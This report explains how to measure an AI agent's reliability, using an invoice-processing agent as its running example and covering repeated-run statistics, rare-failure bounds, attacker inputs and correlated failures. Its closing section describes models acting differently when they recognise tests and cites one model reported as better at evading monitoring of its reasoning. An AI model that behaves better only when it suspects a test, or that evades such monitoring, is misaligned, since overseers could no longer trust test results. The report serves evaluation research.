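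#### Clustering

The standard error for 5,000 runs spread across 50 tasks should be calculated from the 50 task averages. A common mistake is to treat the runs as 5,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points, about a sixth of the correct figure.

Tasks can also be related. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When he allowed for the grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The wholesaler's invoices are related too, because an agent that misreads one invoice from a supplier will probably misread the next one in the same layout. Suppose the 500 invoices come from 50 suppliers, ten from each, and the scores of two invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the 500 invoices give about as much information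 as 179 unrelated ones. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does these calculations. According to its documentation, two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above a half and always wrongly where it was below. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs cannot reduce the variance between questions.

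#### An agent that rarely fails

The invoice agent's measured rate was 98 per cent, so B and W add up to 0.0196. With 500 invoices run ten times each, the standard error could range from 0.2 percentage points, if the agent is equally reliable on every invoice, to 0.6, if it always fails on the same ten and never on the rest. In the second case, the test amounts to 490 successes in 500 independent trials. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate than the simple formula for rates near 100 per cent, runs from 96.4 to 98.9 per cent. The wholesaler should then expect between 44 and 146 mistakes a month, assuming live invoices resemble those in the test. If the agent never failed in the test, the simple formula would wrongly give a standard error of zero, and the wholesaler would need a different bound.

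When the wholesaler compares two vendors, it should test both agents on the same invoices and average the differences in score on each invoice. If the two agents' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives half the variance of a comparison on separate sets of invoices. Detecting a small change in one agent over time takes larger samples than most people expect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the grader. It recommends checking whether an apparent advantage holds across tasks or only on some types. For example, the agent with the higher overall score may still be worse at credit notes.

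### How consistent agents are

The fullest study of these questions is by Rabanser and colleagues (ICML 2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on each of the 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but used the default settings for models that reason at length before answering, which don't offer that option.

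They then changed the conditions in three ways. In the first test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In the second, software disrupted a fifth of the agent's tool calls with simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors. In the third, it renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The team combined all this into twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1.

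| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether all runs of a task end the same way |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with faults divided by normal success |
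| | Environment | The same ratio with changed names and formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
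| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of an earlier draft covering 14 models, gave scores from 30 to 75 per cent. Those figures are only a rough guide, because the team later corrected the formula. Even the corrected score is somewhat too high after five runs. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly between success and failure.

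Agents tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order. The cost of a run also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. The wholesaler therefore can't assume that a vendor's upgrade to a larger model will make the agent more consistent.

On robustness, most models did nearly as well with injected faults and changed formats as without them. The fault test was fairly mild, though. According to the published pseudocode, the software retried an affected call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success, before returning an error. Only about 2 per cent of calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

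Paraphrasing did more harm, particularly on GAIA, where several models' scores dropped markedly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the harm because its agents have only a few valid actions, whereas an agent searching the web can go far off track after slightly misreading a question.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested coding, data and function-calling agents in *Consistency as a Testable Property* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that agents that coped well with rewording were systematically brittle when the structure of the task changed. However, their structural changes went deeper. In one, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. In another, the documentation contained decoy functions. The invoice agent gets the same instructions every day, but its invoices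 come in many layouts and its ledger software will get updates, so structural changes are probably the more important test for the wholesaler.

Predictability matters to the wholesaler because it would like the agent to pass doubtful invoices to a clerk. Newer models, particularly Anthropic's, were better calibrated than older ones, meaning their average confidence was closer to their average success rate. But a perfectly calibrated agent could report 70 per cent confidence on every job and succeed on 70 per cent of them, which wouldn't help the wholesaler decide which jobs to check. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence jobs improved most models' results no more than setting aside jobs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The wholesaler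 shouldn't rely on an agent's stated confidence until it has compared the ratings with results on its own invoices.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, but wrong amounts in charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over two years while reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The τ-bench sample is small. If the agents had the same B and W as the 80 per cent agent above, five runs of 26 tasks would give a standard error of 5.5 points for average success, compared with 2.2 points for 165 tasks. Small differences between models on τ-bench therefore mean little. The team also used only one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledges that another could give different results.

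In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that consistency won't matter once agents are accurate enough. They say high-stakes autonomous work would require a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. At 99.9 per cent, the invoice agent would make four mistakes a month. The wholesaler might well accept that if each mistake took up a few minutes of a clerk's time, but not if each was a payment to a fraudster.

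### Longer jobs and chains of agents

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 jobs, grouped by how long each would take a person. They ran each job three times on each of two scaffolds. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3 per cent on jobs of up to five minutes to 59.8 per cent on jobs of five to thirty minutes. It was 50.5 per cent on jobs of thirty minutes to two hours and 52.1 per cent on longer ones.

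The decline depended on the kind of work. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished jobs, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest jobs to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that the time a person needs doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent needs. Document jobs that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming jobs of similar length. This is mildly encouraging for the wholesaler, because matching an invoice is closer to document processing than to programming.

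Khanal and colleagues also tested whether errors are independent. If each step fails independently at the same rate, the success rate should fall from p to p^4 when a job has four times as many steps. For one model, Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33 per cent success on jobs of thirty minutes to two hours, but the model achieved 22 per cent. They conclude that reliability falls faster than independence implies.

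Their full results don't support such a general claim. The same calculation predicts 74 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85 per cent. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted on these jobs, but six of the ten did worse than predicted on jobs of five to thirty minutes, for which they assume twice as many steps. The multiples of two and four are also rough guesses.

They attribute a faster decline to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if a job succeeds only when every step does, a positive correlation makes success more likely for a given error rate per step, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. If success does fall faster on long jobs, a more plausible reason is that the individual steps are harder.

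The same arithmetic applies when several agents work in sequence. Suppose the wholesaler gives five agents one step each: reading the invoice, finding the purchase order, checking the supplier, approving the payment and scheduling it. Each agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes. If their failures are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. For the chain to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

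The chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time if all five agents fail on the same invoices, perhaps because they use the same model and it can't read poor scans, but only 75 per cent of the time if no two agents fail on the same invoice. Independent failures are therefore close to the worst case for a chain. The wholesaler can't tell from separate tests of the five agents where in this range the chain lies. Separate tests may also miss problems at the handovers, since an agent that scored 95 per cent on tidy test inputs may do worse with the previous agent's actual output. The wholesaler should run invoices through the whole chain and grade the final ledger entry.

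Correlated failures make it less useful to have one agent check another. If an agent processes 4,000 invoices a month and gets 5 per cent wrong, it makes 200 mistakes. A second agent that independently misses 5 per cent of those mistakes lets ten through, but one that fails on exactly the same invoices as the first lets all 200 through.

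## Failures too rare for testing to find

An agent may pass every test run and still fail in live work. A clean test shows only that failures are likely to be rare, and the more runs it includes, the rarer they are likely to be.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

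upper bound on p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the agent could still fail as often as once in 1,000 jobs, which would mean four mistakes a month for the wholesaler, or ten for a company with 10,000 jobs a month. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Mistakes in 4,000 invoices a month | Cost at 50 cents a run | Cost with a new invoice for every run |
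|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 40 a month | $150 | $4,350 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 a month | $1,500 | $43,500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 a year | $15,000 | $435,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 21 years | $1.5 million | $43.5 million |

The last column adds the $14 of clerks' time that each new task costs. It is the relevant column if the agent's failures depend on the invoice, because repeated runs of one invoice are then not independent. If the agent processed 500 invoices ten times each without a failure, the results would justify a bound of 3/500 on its failure rate, not 3/5,000. A rate of 3/500 allows 24 mistakes a month. The wholesaler could not collect enough real invoices for the bottom row anyway, since receiving three million would take 62 years.

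How far down the table it needs to go depends on how much harm each failure does. Five delayed payments a year hardly matter, but sending $50,000 to a fraudster five times a year is a serious loss.

### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers have faced this problem in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would have to run a single copy for more than a million years to see one failure, or 10,000 copies side by side for 114 years.

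Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had dropped as its programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend until it met the aircraft standard. On that trend, the last bug the programmers would have to remove would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further time t without a failure, after a clean period t₀, is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The same formula applies to runs, so after 3,000 clean runs this observer should give even odds that the agent will fail at least once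 in the next 3,000, which is less than a month's work for the wholesaler. An observer can justify more confidence only by starting with more, and Littlewood and Strigini wanted scientific grounds for that initial confidence. In other branches of engineering the grounds might be a simple design or a small change to a trusted one, but a buyer who can't see inside the agent has no evidence of either.

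Parts of this argument are weaker for agents. The obstacle for aircraft software was testing time, and Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from more than a million years for a computer that receives ten inputs a second to 16 days for one that receives one a month. They set the exception aside because their paper was about real-time systems, and such slow systems don't usually count as real-time. An invoice agent fits the exception much better than a flight computer does, and copies of it can be tested in parallel. It also doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

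Pooling customers' experience could also help. If a vendor has 1,000 customers like the wholesaler, its agent handles four million invoices a month, enough in principle to bound the failure rate at one in a million within weeks. But the customers would have to notice and report every failure. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another.

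Even when tests are easy to repeat, judging the results remains a problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper in a short article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the grader had therefore become more important. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on how long the tester can run the system without a failure.

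A calculation supports their point about graders. If the wholesaler's grading program misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 clean runs put an upper bound of one in 500 on the failure rate, instead of one in 1,000. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, such as an email that the agent should not have sent, the clean runs give no bound on that kind at all. If the program also raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 runs, somebody would have to read 300 false alarms from a test of three million runs.

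Other parts of the argument apply more strongly to agents. A tester usually doesn't need to retest an input that a conventional program has handled correctly, but an agent's results vary from run to run. Both 1993 papers also assume that the failure rate stays constant, and Littlewood and Strigini add that the test inputs must be statistically representative of live ones. A vendor update or a change in the invoices can make those assumptions false.

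Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from a new period without failures. For an agent, one added sentence in the prompt might affect any invoice, so the count of clean runs should go back to zero. Starting over is easier for the agent's tester, since another 3,000 runs cost only $1,500. But if the vendor wrote the new sentence to correct failures on particular invoices, those invoices are no longer a fair test of it.

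### Getting more from fewer runs

A tester who has some idea where failures occur can test more of those cases, then weight the results to match live work. Suppose 1 per cent of the wholesaler's invoices list a changed bank account. A random sample of 1,000 invoices would contain about ten of them, too few to learn much from. The wholesaler instead tests the agent on 500 invoices with changed accounts and 500 ordinary ones. The agent fails on ten with changed accounts and on none of the ordinary ones. Changed accounts make up 1 per cent of live work but 50 per cent of the test, so each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The estimated live failure rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02 per cent, which is less than one mistake a month.

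This technique is called importance sampling. It has given the wholesaler a good estimate for changed accounts. But only 500 ordinary invoices were tested, so by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about 24 mistakes a month. The small estimate is right only if ordinary invoices are safe, which has hardly been tested.

Taking the idea too far makes the estimate unstable. With 990 changed accounts and ten ordinary invoices, one failure among the ten would count as 99 failures and add almost ten percentage points to the estimate. If none of the ten failed, the estimate would look reassuringly low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that the estimate can collapse even when the test finds more failures than before.

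In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a program to find the risky cases. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Their program starts by sampling the versions evenly, finds which names and numbers appear in the failures, samples those more often, and repeats. At the end it reweights the results as in the invoice example. In the best case, this method reached the same precision as even sampling with 156 times fewer runs.

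The method worked because the failures were concentrated. On one problem, 82 per cent of the failures by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one failure, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Two other models each had a problem on which a single value accounted for most of their failures, 81 per cent for one model and 86 per cent for the other.

An invoice agent may well have such weak spots, but several features of the experiment favored the method. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors that the method is good at finding. For one model, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 with four votes to 16.4 with sixteen, but an agent that handles each invoice once has no vote. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations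 of model and problem with too few observed failures. Their program can't adjust its sampling until at least one run has failed, so it can't help a tester who has seen no failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models internally so that they gave harmful answers more often, then reweighted the answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, left the model unchanged but used its internal signals to identify half-finished answers that looked likely to go wrong, and devoted more of the sampling to continuing those. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so with a closed model like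 the wholesaler's, only the developer could use them. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions, whereas an agent takes many steps.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare bad behaviour from the model's outputs alone. Their method works in stages. It might find the worst tenth of cases, generate more cases like them, then find the worst tenth of those. Three such stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000, although each stage only has to find the worst one in ten. They got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

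But Eshra and colleagues drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they say their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in live use. The method also needs a score that rises as behaviour gets worse. Such a score is easy to define for the excessively long and repetitive answers they measured, but harder to define for an agent that pays either the right account or the wrong one.

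### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach is to use the worst test cases to project how bad the worst live cases will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest such probability will usually be greater among 100,000 queries than among 1,000. They found that it tends to grow predictably with the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten worst test queries and extend it to larger numbers.

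For example, a tester might find that an invoice agent fails on 1 per cent of runs with the worst invoice in 100, and on 5 per cent with the worst in 1,000. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −4.61 and −3.00, so a tenfold increase in invoices shrank the logarithm to 65 per cent of its size. The method assumes that another tenfold increase will shrink it by the same proportion, to −1.95. The tester should therefore expect the agent to fail on about 14 per cent of runs with the worst invoice in 10,000.

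Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, mainly by forecasting whether requests for information about dangerous substances would succeed. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low.

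The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but too rough to set the wholesaler's insurance.

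The forecast depends on only ten cases, so one unusual invoice can shift it, and the test may be too small to show how extreme cases behave. The forecast also assumes that test and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt. In most of their experiments, they could read the probabilities directly from the model, but a buyer would have to estimate them from repeated runs. Running 1,000 invoices 100 times each would cost $50,000, and if none of those runs failed, the buyer would have nothing to extrapolate from.

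An estimate based on particular test cases may not hold when the wording changes slightly. Angell and colleagues had a separate model rephrase each harmful question 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question, the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent under the worst rephrasing.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

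All these calculations assume that the tester can estimate how often cases arrive, which isn't true of a fraudster's invoices. If one ordinary invoice in a million triggered a flaw, the wholesaler would encounter it by chance about once in 21 years. But a fraudster who knows the trigger can put it in every invoice he sends, and the wholesaler can't use the one-in-a-million figure to predict how soon that will happen.

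Red teams, who search for such flaws on a company's behalf, have the opposite limitation. They can show that a flaw exists, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure "is not the same as estimating its probability". Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

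An attacker can also keep trying. By the rule of three, if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on five small open models, using 313 harmful questions and no special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each question, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 answers to each question, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

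Some of that increase could come from the grading model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63 per cent of the questions as having had a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grading model's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers. The tests also used chat models answering single questions, so the percentages do not apply to an agent with tools. Repeated attempts still make at least one failure more likely, though, and an invoice agent reads text from strangers as part of its job.

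The wholesaler would probably notice 300 forged invoices from one sender. But if the agent is on general sale, the fraudster can buy it and try his forgeries on it in private, with the same cheap, repeatable runs that a buyer uses for testing. He then needs to send the wholesaler only the invoice that worked.

For hostile inputs, a tester should therefore report what the skilled people attacking the agent knew about it, how long they had, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. The tester should not convert the result into mistakes per month. The wholesaler also needs a safeguard that works even when the agent has been fooled, such as a limit on how much the agent can pay without a clerk's approval.

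### One flaw in every copy

An agent that misreads an unfamiliar invoice layout can get every invoice in that layout wrong, whereas a bookkeeper who misreads it gets only her own share wrong. Suppose 40 invoices arrive in a new layout. Each bookkeeper or agent has a 10 per cent chance of misreading it, and whoever does so gets all of their invoices wrong. The firm should expect four mistakes on average, whether it splits the invoices equally among ten bookkeepers or gives them all to one agent. But the chance that at least half the invoices go wrong is about one in 600 with the bookkeepers, assuming they err independently, and one in ten with the agent, because it gets either all 40 wrong or none.

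The same flaw affects the vendor's other customers. If 1,000 companies each receive 40 such invoices, the agent gets 40,000 wrong, and the vendor faces claims from all its customers in the same month. A fraudster who finds a forged invoice that works on one company can send it to the others. The one advantage of identical copies is that a repair can reach them all at once, whereas a firm would have to retrain its bookkeepers one by one.

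Aircraft engineers hoped to avoid shared flaws by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

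Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. The same reasoning applies to two agents from different vendors. Suppose 1 per cent of invoices are hard and each agent fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others, so each fails on one invoice in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all invoices, both would fail on one in a million. If their failures are independent only among the hard invoices, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is one invoice in 10,000, or a hundred times as many.

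The wholesaler can't assume that its two agents are better than that. To show by testing that they fail together on no more than one invoice in a million, it would need to run them on about three million invoices without a joint failure. The second agent was meant to make that impossible test unnecessary. A short program that compares the account number on each payment with the one on file may be a better check, because it doesn't read the rest of the invoice and so can't be misled by it.

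## Whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test

All these bounds depend on the agent treating a test invoice as it would a real one. It may behave differently if it recognises the test, and test material often contains clues, such as a supplier named Example Ltd or a mailbox that holds only one invoice with a suspicious bank account. People tend to behave better while an auditor is watching, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing might do the same.

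Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may not use it unless asked, and may not act differently when it does. An agent might identify tests perfectly when asked, yet never consider whether it is being tested while it matches invoices. Or it might note in its reasoning that an invoice looks planted, then handle it like any other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Only a change in behaviour makes a pass rate misleading, but researchers have mostly studied recognition, which is easier to measure.

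### Asking a model about transcripts

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it the transcript of a conversation or an agent's run and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' runs.

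The scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model rates three test transcripts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every test transcript above every real one gives 1.

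The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it stays the same if a question makes the model equally suspicious of every transcript. The share of tests that the model recognises depends on how readily it calls something a test, so an AUROC of 0.83 doesn't mean that it recognises 83 per cent of them.

Li and colleagues updated the method and applied it to 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and its rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well score higher.

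Li and colleagues also found a bias in earlier work by Needham and colleagues, who had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. A question that works on one model can do little better than chance on another, and using one fixed set understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts.

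The other bias comes from which model wrote the real transcripts. When six models judged one another's real coding sessions, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. If the real transcripts come from one model and the test transcripts from another, a judge can score well just by telling the two models' styles apart. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own text didn't remove the effect. The wholesaler's test and live records in such a comparison should therefore come from the same agent.

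Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also puts the idea of a test into its context. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while doing the work. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

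### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that simulated work can be hard to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, a programming agent. They then ran the same jobs in a simulation where another model played the user and wrote the tools' output. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

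The institute had built the simulation to see whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and the models easily told those scenarios from real work. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the environment, such as implausible tool output, from clues in the task itself. A tester can remove environmental clues with enough effort, but clues in the task may be unavoidable, since a test of how an agent handles a rare and dangerous situation has to contain one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reached a similar conclusion about open models, whose suspicion depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

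The wholesaler can probably make its ordinary test invoices pass for real ones, but its forged invoices are likely to look like tests. Souly and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour in a test is still a fair guide if a real job of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion. A real fraudster's invoice also looks suspicious. The results become misleading when the agent suspects the test version more often than the real one.

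### Reading the reasoning and the activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a tester can count how often they mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In the institute's scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did this in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. But a mention is weak evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility, carry on with the task, and later reason confidently as if the task were real.

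Counting how often agents mention a test can also miss many cases in which they recognise one. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't see its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without a reasoning mode mentioned tests in less than 1 per cent of cases, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested. A buyer often sees only a summary of an agent's reasoning, or none of it.

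Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, can look for signs that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts in which one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the differences across pairs to get a direction in the space of activations. A probe then scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

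At the best layer of each of six open models, a probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (at most 0.19), and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. A probe and a count of written signs of awareness can therefore give quite different results for the same model. The probe may also have picked up differences in style between the benchmark prompts and the real conversations.

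There is no independent record of what a model believes, so nobody can check a probe against the truth. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, who translate activations into short written descriptions, acknowledge this and instead check that the readings change as expected. They found signs of suspicion more often in test transcripts than in live traffic, and less often after a rewrite made the tests more realistic.

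Buyers of closed agents must rely on what developers publish about their models' internals, mainly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that a judge model concluded that internal signs of test awareness had shaped a real choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card doesn't show whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't use the 43 per cent to correct a test score. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, quotes the company as reporting more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found the newer model better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in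 some tests, which makes counts of how often it mentions being tested less trustworthy.

### Evidence from steering

If a direction in a model's activations represents "this is a test", researchers can add or subtract it while the model works and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is called activation steering. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that steering significantly affected how open models handled harmful requests, with different effects in different models. In a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

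According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues checked steering on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, and found that steering made the model behave during a test as it did with real users.

If a model refuses less after being steered to be less suspicious of a test, the natural reading is that it takes less care when it is less suspicious. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the steered direction may instead overlap with the one that produces refusals. Subtracting it would then weaken refusals whatever the model believed about being tested.

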